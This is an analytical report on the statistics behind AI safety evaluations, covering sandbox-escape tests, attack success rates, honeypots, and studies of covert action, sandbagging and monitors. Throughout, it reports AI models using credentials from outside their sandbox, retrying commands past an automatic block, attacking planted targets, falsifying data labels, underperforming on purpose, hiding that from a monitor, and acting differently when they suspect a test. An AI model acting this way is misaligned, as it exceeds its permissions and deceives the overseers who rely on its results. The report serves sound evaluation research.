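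Attack success rates are even lower for coding agents. When Mythos Preview did not use extended reasoning, attackers succeeded in 0.03% of attempts, which was a single success according to the guide. One success rounds to 0.03% if there were between about 2,900 and 4,000 attempts, so Anthropic probably made around 3,300. The interval for one success in 3,300 attempts runs from 0.001% to 0.17%. With extended reasoning the rate was 0.0%, but a test of the same size cannot distinguish that from 0.03%.

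In the Opus 4.8 system card, attacks on a coding agent succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts could be anywhere from 7% to 52% without safeguards and from 2% to 19% with them. The upper limits assume that every scenario is equally vulnerable and that attackers learn nothing from failure, so attackers who do learn could exceed them.

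Superalign, a vendor of security software, writes that attackers had no success against Opus 4.6 in coding environments "across 200 attempts", without specifying whether that is the total or the number per environment. If it is the total, the result rules out only success rates above 1.5% per attempt, whereas 200 attempts in each of many environments would be much stronger evidence. Other developers have disclosed less. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card does not show how attack success changes over repeated attempts, and that Google's Gemini 3 card gives relative improvements without absolute rates.

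### The sandbox test

Companies often run agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks the agent can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that Anthropic tested what its models do when they find a flaw in a sandbox, using more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened one. In most of them, the model could complete its task only by escaping. Anthropic counted how often the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

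The article gives percentages without intervals and omits the number of attempts per scenario. The intervals below assume exactly 1,800 scenarios with one attempt each.

| Model | Scenarios in which the model used outside material | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 2.4% to 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 2.6% to 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 4.2% to 6.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 19% to 23% |
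| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 37% to 41% |

Mythos 5.2 used outside material in about 56 scenarios and Opus 5.5 in about 59. The difference of 0.2 percentage points has a standard error of 0.6 points, so two models with identical true rates would differ by at least 0.2 points about three-quarters of the time. Either model could be better by roughly a point. If the true rates were 3.1% and 3.3%, Anthropic would need about 120,000 scenarios per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

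Comparing the models scenario by scenario, as Miller recommends for benchmarks, would not make Mythos 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 statistically significant. The comparison would favour Mythos 5.2 most if Opus 5.5 failed in every scenario where Mythos 5.2 failed, plus a few more. These percentages allow at most about five extra scenarios. If each was equally likely to go against either model, all five would go the same way 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

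The larger gaps in the table are real. Sonnet 5.5 is two points worse than Mythos 5.2, a gap of about three standard errors, though how firm that gap is depends on whether the scenarios were independent. The improvement since Mythos 5 is far too large to be sampling error.

Two weeks after the release, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described Siren, which appears to be a version of the same test. Siren gives a model routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something useful outside them. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that Anthropic built 26 sandboxes from five common tools and ran six models through more than 1,700 scenarios.

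If the 1,800 scenarios on the card also came from 26 sandboxes, there were about 69 per sandbox. A model that spots the flaw in one scenario may well spot it in most of the others from the same sandbox. With an intraclass correlation of only 0.03, the value Qiu found for programming tasks from the same project, the 1,800 scenarios would carry as much information as about 590 independent ones. The interval for Mythos 5.2 would widen to between 2.0% and 4.8%, and the gap to Sonnet 5.5 would shrink to less than two standard errors. These figures are illustrative, since the correlation in the sandbox test could be higher or lower.

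The same correlation matters even more for a result of zero. If a model had used outside material in none of the 1,800 scenarios, the test would have excluded rates above 0.17%, assuming the scenarios were independent. With 590 effective scenarios, the bound would be 0.5%. If all scenarios in a sandbox always had the same outcome, the effective sample size would be 26, the number of sandboxes, and the bound would be 11%.

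Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and misusing it, which means using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task permits. According to Clubic, the newest models (Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series) looked or tried to look outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. Anthropic then tried three countermeasures together: a description of the sandbox and its rules in the model's instructions, tools for reporting a flaw, and an automatic check on each command. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the rate of misuse fell to 0% for five of the six models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

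One event in 1,700 scenarios would round to 0.1%, so the 0% for five of the six models presumably means no events, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.18%. The 0.1% for Mythos 5 would be one or two scenarios, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, even though Mythos 5 was by far the worst of the six without the countermeasures. A buyer therefore cannot use these results to tell which protected model is safest. The results do show that the countermeasures work, since even the best model misused outside material in about ten scenarios without them.

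Changing the instructions affected the results much more than sampling error could. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the newest models reached outside it in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, compared with 21% to 32% before. The rate fell by some 20 points, while the intervals in the table above are one to four points wide. A precise rate for one set of instructions therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate under another.

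Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out that the percentages also don't estimate how often agents misbehave in everyday use. Anthropic planted the temptation in every scenario and added messages that urged the agent to search everywhere or to hurry. As with the bank's test messages, the everyday rate depends on how often such a temptation arises. If it arose in one agent task in a thousand, Mythos 5.2 would use outside material in about 31 tasks per million.

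### What these budgets exclude at 0.1% and 0.01%

The next table gives how many samples each test uses, how Anthropic scores it, and what it could reveal about a behaviour that occurs in one sample per thousand or one per ten thousand. The last two columns treat all samples as independent, so they show the best case.

| Test | Items and samples per item | What Anthropic counts or scores | 95% upper bound after no events | Chance of seeing a 0.1% behaviour at least once | Chance of seeing a 0.01% behaviour at least once |
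|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests (Opus 5.5) | neither in the card's summary | share of harmless replies | cannot be calculated | cannot be calculated | cannot be calculated |
| Multi-turn conversations (Opus 5.5) | neither in the card's summary | handling of the conversation | cannot be calculated | cannot be calculated | cannot be calculated |
| Behavioural audit (Mythos Preview) | about 1,150 scenarios, 2 sessions each | judge's score for each transcript | 0.13% of sessions | 90% | 21% |
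| Browser attacks (Opus 4.8) | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | successful attempts and breached environments | 0.23% of attempts, 2.3% of environments | 72% | 12% |
| Coding attacks (Mythos Preview) | about 3,300 attempts, inferred from the rate | successful attempts | 0.09% of attempts | 96% | 28% |
| Sandbox test (Mythos 5.2) | over 1,800 scenarios, apparently 1 attempt each | use of outside material | 0.17% of scenarios | 83% | 16% |

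These tests would more often than not detect a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 0.1%, but only the coding attacks could rule one out at that rate. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% would take 30,000 samples without the behaviour, which is nine times the number in the coding test and 17 times the number in the sandbox test. A behaviour at 0.01% would most likely not appear in any single row, and the rows cannot simply be added together, because a model that resists attacks on its browser may still misuse a password it finds.

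Anthropic doesn't claim to exclude such rates. It states its conclusions in words rather than as statistical bounds, and bases them on more than the counts. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is "very unlikely" in its models. It supports this with four claims, only one of which concerns the results of the alignment tests. The others concern experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes that Anthropic deliberately designed to go wrong, and how it trained the models in question. Each claim alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

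A model with pervasive misalignment, meaning one that pursued the wrong aims in most situations, would show it within a few dozen samples, so 2,300 sessions are ample for detecting it. Small samples can miss misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. Anthropic makes a weaker claim about this context-dependent kind, which is that the expected harm is low. The report's listed limitations include the possibility that some context-dependent forms are harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, and that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

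The overall verdict has also changed for reasons other than test scores. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. By September, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as "low", one step worse. Its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". Those disclosures concerned how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Mythos 5.2 kept the "low" rating in November, although its rate in the sandbox test was less than a tenth of Mythos 5's.

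Phrases such as "we have not found evidence" need the most care. The Opus 5.5 card uses this one about critical-severity jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. How much the finding rules out depends on how many varied attempts testers made, and the card's summary does not give that number. By contrast, Anthropic's announcement of the same model reports that Opus 5.5 succeeded "39 of 40 times" at making a web app load faster. From that count, a reader can calculate a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99.9% for the success rate.

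## OpenAI's system cards and Apollo Research's tests of covert action

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports that both models performed similarly to their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment evaluations. But they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse because jailbreak resistance had dropped.

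How much a claim that two models behave "similarly" rules out depends on the number of samples. Suppose GPT-6 Astra never misbehaved in 300 samples of some test, and its successor misbehaves 0.5% of the time. The successor would still have a 22% chance of finishing 300 samples without misbehaving, in which case the two models would look identical. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra describes many of its tests in detail, but it gives raw counts for some and only percentages for others.

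### What a score of 0.99 can mean

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures disallowed content with "production benchmarks", sets of conversations that represent difficult examples from real traffic. The score is the share of safe replies. OpenAI wrote in a 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 card that language models grade the replies on benchmarks of this kind. OpenAI's description of the GPT-6 Astra test doesn't give the number of conversations, the number of samples on each or an interval. Without them, a score of 0.99 could mean any of the following.

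| Replies graded | Unsafe replies | 95% interval for the unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Rounding adds to the uncertainty. A score of 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which means an unsafe rate between 0.5% and 1.5%. Even with a score of 1.00, as many as one reply in 200 could be unsafe. Grading errors can shift the score further.

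The score also can't be converted into a rate for ordinary users. OpenAI built the benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also warns that policies, graders and data sets change from card to card, so readers should generally not compare scores across cards. For the same reason, researchers can't pool the samples in successive cards to get a tighter bound, even though OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists eight recent cards and addenda, including October updates for two smaller releases, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

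In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI stated that it runs safety evaluations, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning setting, because most usage happens there, and runs capability tests at the highest. A safety evaluation that finds no failures at the lowest setting puts no upper bound on the failure rate at higher settings.

For jailbreaks from a fixed set of attacks, OpenAI does publish 95% intervals. They allow a reader to work out roughly how many independent prompts lie behind a score:

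n ≈ 3.84 × p(1 − p) / w²,

where p is the refusal rate and w is half the width of the interval. In its post on preparing Astra for release, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the interval around 91.5% were two points either side, there would be about 750 prompts. The gap between the two models is so large that 50 prompts each would have established it.

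Some scores imply a minimum sample size even when no confidence interval is reported. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.99% of attempts by users to override its higher-priority instructions. If that is a plain share of attempts, the test must have included at least about 6,700, because one failure in a smaller test would round to 99.98% or less. Astra scored 99.79% against instructions hidden in third-party content. But on a different set of such attacks, from Gray Swan, OpenAI estimates that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios.

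### Zeros in the alignment tests

In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, a second model called Auto-review checks certain commands and can block them. OpenAI built a test in which every sample starts just after Auto-review has blocked a command. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of samples, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of samples, it exploited gaps in the set-up. GPT-6 Astra did neither in any sample.

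The text doesn't give the number of samples for this test, but the 0.3% implies at least 286. One event rounds to 0.3% only with 286 to 400 samples, and two or more events would require a larger test. If OpenAI also ran 286 samples with Astra, the zero would exclude rates above 1.0%, which is more than enough to show that Astra retries blocked commands less often than Sol. It would not show that Astra exploits the gaps less often, which is the more serious behaviour, because a model that did so 0.3% of the time would show no cases in 286 samples 42% of the time.

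Another test places a *honeypot*, a tempting target outside the assigned task, next to extremely hard hacking problems. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of samples and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test, perhaps at other settings. OpenAI also reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on this test, which implies at least 400 samples. Zero attacks in 400 independent samples would rule out attack rates above 0.75%.

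But all of those samples involved the same two planted services. Under the extreme assumption that Astra's choice depended entirely on the service, the 400 samples would count as two, and the bound would be 78%. On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to stress that an absence of failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It describes the honeypot result as limited evidence about other tasks.

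OpenAI's workplace tests illustrate how little a result of zero can mean. OpenAI put its models into simulated email, sales and project-management software and counted harmful outcomes, with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask for approval. Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of cases without the policy and 0.3% with it. Instructions to ask first are unlikely to make a model more disruptive, so the true rate is more plausibly a few in a thousand in both conditions, and the test without the policy happened to miss it.

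The text compares the models by ratio on two tests of honesty. Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra, and was ten times as likely not to admit that its search tool was missing. If the tenfold ratio came from ten failures against one in equally large tests, its 95% interval would run from 1.4 to more than 400.

The same card includes counts for the UK AI Security Institute's results. In the Institute's simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked targets on the internet in 60 of 499 samples (12%, interval 9% to 15%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%, interval 0.05% to 1.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The clearer instructions reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. At a rate of 0.4%, a test with 100 samples would miss it 67% of the time. The 12% is lower than the 29.2% that the Institute published later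 in September, so the two figures probably describe different conditions or count different things.

### Best of five, one of four and majority votes

OpenAI scores its tests of dangerous skills differently. ExploitBench asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component, with five attempts at each flaw and credit for everything it achieves in any of them. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspects that exposure to historical flaws in training inflated this result. More attempts would not correct for that.

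SRE-Bench asks the model to work out what compiled programs do without seeing their source code. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. No whole number of the benchmark's 262 tasks comes to 55.9%, so that figure is presumably an average over several attempts. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved 96% of them within four attempts, but it failed about 31% of them four times in a row.

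Those 262 tasks come from only 19 programs, so they carry less information than 262 unrelated ones. This matters more for Sol, whose failures may be concentrated in a few programs, than for Astra, which failed only two tasks.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, recorded in July 2025 how seven developers used repeated attempts in tests of dangerous skills. Anthropic reported pass@30 for hacking challenges and pass@5 for long questions on virology. OpenAI reported pass@12 for hacking challenges, often pass@1 for tests of AI self-improvement, and consensus@32 for multiple-choice questions on biological risk. In consensus@32, the model answers 32 times and only its most common answer counts. Google DeepMind and Meta did not mention their choices about repeated attempts, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had reported no such tests.

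The choice can change a score completely. The next table assumes independent attempts and, for the majority vote, a single plausible wrong answer.

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@4 | pass@12 | pass@30 | Majority of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 46% | 79% | 0% |
| 20% | 59% | 93% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 60% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 87% |

A model that solves a task once in 20 attempts on average would thus score 79% on that task under Anthropic's pass@30 and 46% under OpenAI's pass@12. Pass@k is more cautious than a majority vote for testing dangerous skills, because a majority vote hides any answer that the model gives only occasionally.

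OpenAI also leans towards caution by reporting a second score that counts a model's refusals to answer biology questions as correct answers. On a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 38 correct answers (63%) to 54 (90%). The increase is larger than the sampling error, which is about 12 percentage points either way.

The alignment tests have no equivalent adjustment. OpenAI reports the share of samples in which the model misbehaved. A reported rate of 0.3% would become up to 1.2% under pass@4 and up to 8.6% under pass@30. Either of these higher figures could be more relevant when an agent meets the same obstacle repeatedly.

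The company Irregular tested Astra on three sets of hacking challenges, and OpenAI's summary combines counts of challenges solved at least once with average success rates. On one set, Astra solved 9 of 10 challenges at least once and Sol 6 of 10, a difference that chance would produce about 30% of the time. The summary does not include the number of attempts per challenge. The average success rates, which use more of the information, were 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges in another set, which is compatible with success on up to 35% of similar ones.

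### Training a model not to act covertly

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the secret pursuit of aims that their developers did not intend. Its 2025 study with OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, measured *covert actions* as a proxy for scheming. These include secretly breaking a rule and deliberately underperforming on a test. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. They then tested both on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments that differed from the training material.

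The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The samples must have included repeats, because 0.4% of 180 is less than one covert action.

By the formula for effective sample size, repeated runs in one environment count as at most 1/r independent samples, where r is the correlation between them. The 180 environments therefore give at most 1,800 effective samples if r is 0.1 and 360 if r is 0.5, even with thousands of runs in each. The standard error of the 0.4% would be at least 0.15 percentage points if r is 0.1 and 0.33 if r is 0.5.

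The fall from 13% is far larger than either error, so the training clearly worked on these tests. It is much less certain how far the remaining rate is from zero, or whether o4-mini ended up better than o3. If all 26 evaluations had equal weight, the 0.4% could come from a rate of 10% on one evaluation and zero on the other 25.

The study also found that the models often recognised they were in an alignment test, and its experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement might therefore not carry over to ordinary use, and running more samples in the same environments would not show how much.

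### Seventeen false labels in 10,000 samples

Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in six environments in 2026. It had three days for the tests and access to the model's reasoning for two of them. One environment simulated a research project on the welfare of AI models, in which the model had to label data and could falsify the labels. OpenAI reported the following results.

| Model and condition | Samples with false labels | Rate | 95% interval |
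|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 of 100 | 36% | 27% to 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| GPT-6 Astra, after an explanation of the harm | 0 of 20,000 | 0% | up to 0.015% |

A test with the usual number of samples would probably have missed this behaviour. A set of 100 samples of Astra, the number Apollo used for Sol, would have contained no false labels 84% of the time, and a set of 1,000 would have contained none 18% of the time. At the earlier rate, the 20,000 samples in the last row would have contained about 34 false labels, so the explanation of the harm must have had an effect.

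All 30,000 Astra samples come from this one task, so the intervals apply only to it, and another task might have a rate of 5% or 0%. Apollo could have spread the same 30,000 samples over 300 tasks, with 100 samples each. It would then have learned which tasks provoke the behaviour, but finding no cases in a task's 100 samples would have excluded only rates above 3% for that task.

In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the highest setting. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

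If Astra falsifies labels only when it doesn't suspect a test, the measured rate is easy to correct. For example, if it suspected a test in half of the labelling samples, the rate in the other half would be 0.34%. That is twice the overall rate, but still so small that it would hardly change anyone's view of the model. The greater difficulty is that a model can suspect a test without writing so. In the worst case, Astra suspected a test in nearly every sample, and the 30,000 samples are then very weak evidence of how it behaves outside tests. Mowshowitz makes this argument about GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of test awareness than its predecessor, and he interprets its similar scores on the alignment tests as a regression.

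### Deliberate underperformance

A model could hide dangerous skills by deliberately answering badly in a test, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for this in a context where high scores might lead developers to remove the model's knowledge or block its release. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of a question-answering test and 99.6% on a third task, which measured strategic deception.

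Because the scores are near perfect, a single deliberate error would be visible. However, the scores are published without the number of questions. If the 99.6% score reflects one wrong answer, the test had between 223 and 285 questions, and more wrong answers would mean a larger test. One mistake in 250 questions is not a sign of strategic behavior. If the other two tests had 250 questions each, a perfect score on one of them would rule out deliberate errors on more than 1.2% of such questions.

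Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of the samples where high scores had bad consequences, and in 0% of the samples where they didn't. The model evidently recognised the test from the set-up. Counting only the samples without such signs leaves 120 of 250 and raises the bound to 2.5%.

OpenAI also measured how well GPT-6 Astra can hide sandbagging when told to sandbag, and it reports the sample size for this test. On 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, with three samples each, Astra lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately failed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor caught nearly all of them.

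This test is smaller than its 1,200 samples suggest, because the monitor can only be judged on deliberate failures. A drop of 15.9 points amounts to about 190 samples. At a detection rate of 11%, the 95% interval would be 7% to 16% if those samples were independent, and 5% to 21% if Astra failed the same 64 or so questions all three times. The contrast with Sol is clear in either case.

This problem gets worse as models misbehave less often. OpenAI had to instruct Astra to attack the honeypot to measure how many attacks a monitor would catch, because the model so rarely attacked it unprompted. In some other monitoring tests, OpenAI leaves out a result if there were fewer than three cases of the relevant behaviour. Three is a low threshold, since a monitor that catches three out of three may still miss up to 63% of cases.

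Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra also held back in OpenAI's biology tests without being instructed to, because outside evaluators disagreed. Sequitur Research found large improvements over GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio found gains and losses, and two experts thought the new model weak at devising threats. Sandbagging could produce this pattern, but so could three different tests with modest numbers of questions, and comparing scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

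### Rules for reporting attempts

OpenAI published its playbook in May 2026 as advice to outside evaluators. OpenAI asks them to state which claim a test supports: that a model can do something, that a safeguard holds, or that one model outperforms another. It also asks them to report details including the number of turns and tokens, the attempts and retries, the time taken, the cost and, where applicable, the expected cost per success. The playbook does not list the number of tasks, a confidence interval or the highest rate of a behavior that is still possible when a test finds no cases.

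The cost per success shows how much an attacker would need to spend when the success rate is low. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. After n attempts with no success, the rule of three limits p to 3/n, so the expected cost of a success is at least c × n/3, one third of what the evaluator spent. An evaluator who spends $6,000 on attempts that all fail can conclude, at 95% confidence, only that a success would cost an attacker more than about $2,000 on average.

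OpenAI's own system card for GPT-6 Astra follows this advice unevenly. It mostly gives counts for the results from Apollo, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, and for OpenAI's largest alignment test, a replay of 54,218 tasks from its employees' real work. But the text gives percentages for the Auto-review, honeypot and workplace tests, which support much of the claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol.

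Later comparisons of developers offer little help with this. Free Systems' *Model Cards* covers 28 cards from nine developers, including every developer the Future of Life Institute compared except Zhipu AI, and presents them as trading cards for exploring what companies disclose. Its entry for GPT-6 Astra lists the system card's length as 28,000 words and leads with the model's scores on reasoning and mathematics. The Institute's 2025 table is more useful for finding out whether a developer tried each item once or 30 times, but it covers only tests of skill.

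The playbook also leaves open how outside evaluators should test for misaligned tendencies because, OpenAI writes in a footnote, the effect of the *harness*, another word for the scaffold, needs more study. The harness affects what a sample means as well as the result. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking a rule each time it meets an obstacle. In a harness that stops at the first obstacle, it breaks the rule in 1% of samples. In one that continues through five obstacles, it breaks the rule at least once in 4.9% of samples. Zero violations in 300 samples excludes a rate of 1% per sample in either harness, but in the second that corresponds to a rate of 0.2% per obstacle.

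## Forecasting rare behaviours from a small evaluation sample

If a behaviour is too rare to appear in a test, counting occurrences gives only an upper bound on its rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure how likely each query is to produce the behaviour, and use these probabilities to predict what a model will do over far more queries than they tested. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

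### Why the riskiest queries matter

The method uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it contains the behaviour. These probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a few queries may account for most of the risk. If 9,999 of 10,000 queries each have a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful reply and the remaining one has a 30% chance, nearly all harmful replies will come from that one query.

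A larger deployment contains riskier queries simply because it draws more of them. A kind of query that makes up one in 100,000 has a 1% chance of turning up among 1,000 evaluation queries and a 63% chance of turning up among 100,000 deployment queries. Jones and colleagues therefore define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds:

P(elicitation probability ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n.

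An evaluation with 1,000 queries gives a rough value for Q(1,000), because about one query in the set should reach it. The evaluation gives no direct information about Q(1,000,000), which has to be forecast.

Q(n) can be used to forecast three quantities. The *worst-query risk*, which Q(n) forecasts directly, is the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once.

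### From 1,000 scores to a forecast

The evaluator first estimates the elicitation probability p of every evaluation query and turns it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Higher scores mean riskier queries. The two logarithms spread out probabilities that would otherwise bunch up near zero and guarantee that any extrapolated score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

Next, the evaluator takes the ten highest scores and estimates how rare each one is. If there are 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 should score as high as the top one, and about one in 100 as high as the tenth. With S(ψ) as the share of queries that score above ψ, the method fits a straight line through those ten points by least squares:

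ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Setting S equal to 1/n and solving for the score extends the line to any number of queries, and reversing the transformation gives the probability:

score exceeded by one query in n = −(ln n + b)/a, and Q(n) = exp(−exp((ln n + b)/a)).

(The paper prints the first of these formulas with the wrong sign before b.) The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the largest draw follows one of three families of distributions. For the Gumbel family, ln S falls along a straight line at high scores, so Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method. They expect this family by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably with more computation.

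This example uses the bank from the first section, with invented numbers. Its tester has 1,000 messages that ask for another customer's balance and knows the probability that each one leads to a disclosure. The first four rows show some of the ten highest probabilities, and the last three come from extending the line.

| | Share of messages at least this risky | Disclosure probability | Score ψ |
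|---|---|---|---|
| 10th highest | 1 in 100 | 0.010% | −2.22 |
| 5th highest | 1 in 200 | 0.021% | −2.13 |
| 2nd highest | 1 in 500 | 0.054% | −2.02 |
| Highest | 1 in 1,000 | 0.10% | −1.93 |
| Forecast | 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | −1.64 |
| Forecast | 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | −1.36 |
| Forecast | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4% | −1.07 |

The line has a = −8.0 and b = −22.4. A straight line in these units means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the probability by a constant, so readers can check the forecasts without a and b. Here the probability rises from 10^−4 to 10^−3, so the constant is 3/4. The next two tenfold increases give probabilities of 10^−2.25, or 0.56%, and 10^−1.69, or 2.1%.

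For 100,000 messages, the worst-query risk is 2.1%. About one in 6.6 million messages has a disclosure probability above 10%. The aggregate risk is much higher than the worst-query risk. If the model answers each message once, the riskiest 1,000 have about a 40% chance of producing at least one disclosure, and the single riskiest message accounts for only about 4% of the disclosures expected from those 1,000. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high probability.

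### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous topics, ten chemical and nine biological. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals wrote 100,000 queries per topic. The researchers mostly measured the probability that the model under test would reply with one fixed sentence containing the harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both (the versions before post-training). Evaluation sets had 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets 10,000 to 90,000.

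To test for misaligned choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also given 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) drawn from a set of 100,000. The elicitation probability was the model's probability of choosing the misaligned option.

The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

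| What the researchers forecast | Error of the Gumbel-tail method | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 (a factor of about 50) | 2.4 (about 230) |
| Share of queries above a threshold, for a key word in that sentence | 0.8 (about 6) | 3.7 (about 4,500) |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence in deployment | 1.3 (about 20) | 2.5 (about 330) |
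| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 (about 1.1) | 0.12 (about 1.3) |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 (about 11) | 4.1 (about 12,500) |

The Gumbel-tail method clearly beats this baseline, but its average error is still large, at a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts for harmful sentences were within a factor of ten. If that share and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error rose from a factor of about 22 with 1,000 evaluation queries to about 105 with 100. With 100 evaluation queries and a deployment of 10,000 queries, the method did no better than the baseline.

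The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail forecasts for the harmful sentence were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

In an experiment closer to what a developer wants to know, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries, and counted a reply as harmful if it contained the key word. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in the evaluation set would also be the highest in deployment gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. The deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and the behaviours were fairly common.

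Jones and colleagues claim their method can forecast across up to three orders of magnitude, from 100 queries to 90,000. Real deployments would need far longer extrapolations, such as the six orders of magnitude from 1,000 queries to a billion. The researchers expect the method to extend that far because the line on the graph only has to go a little further. But they also found that the forecasts tended to be too high and that this error grew with the length of the extrapolation, which gives some reason for doubt.

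The method also gives a single number without an interval, and the researchers leave uncertainty estimates to later work, so it can't replace the 3/n bound, which holds for independent samples however risk is distributed. The forecast in the example is a much lower rate than 1,000 samples without the behaviour could establish, but it holds only if the linear trend continues.

### Does the line continue?

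The forecast requires deployment queries to come from the same distribution as evaluation queries. Jones and colleagues assumed this and varied only the number of queries. But users change what they ask once a model improves, and attackers adapt to its refusals. A company could draw its evaluation set from past traffic, which would help with changes in what users ask but not much with attackers who adapt.

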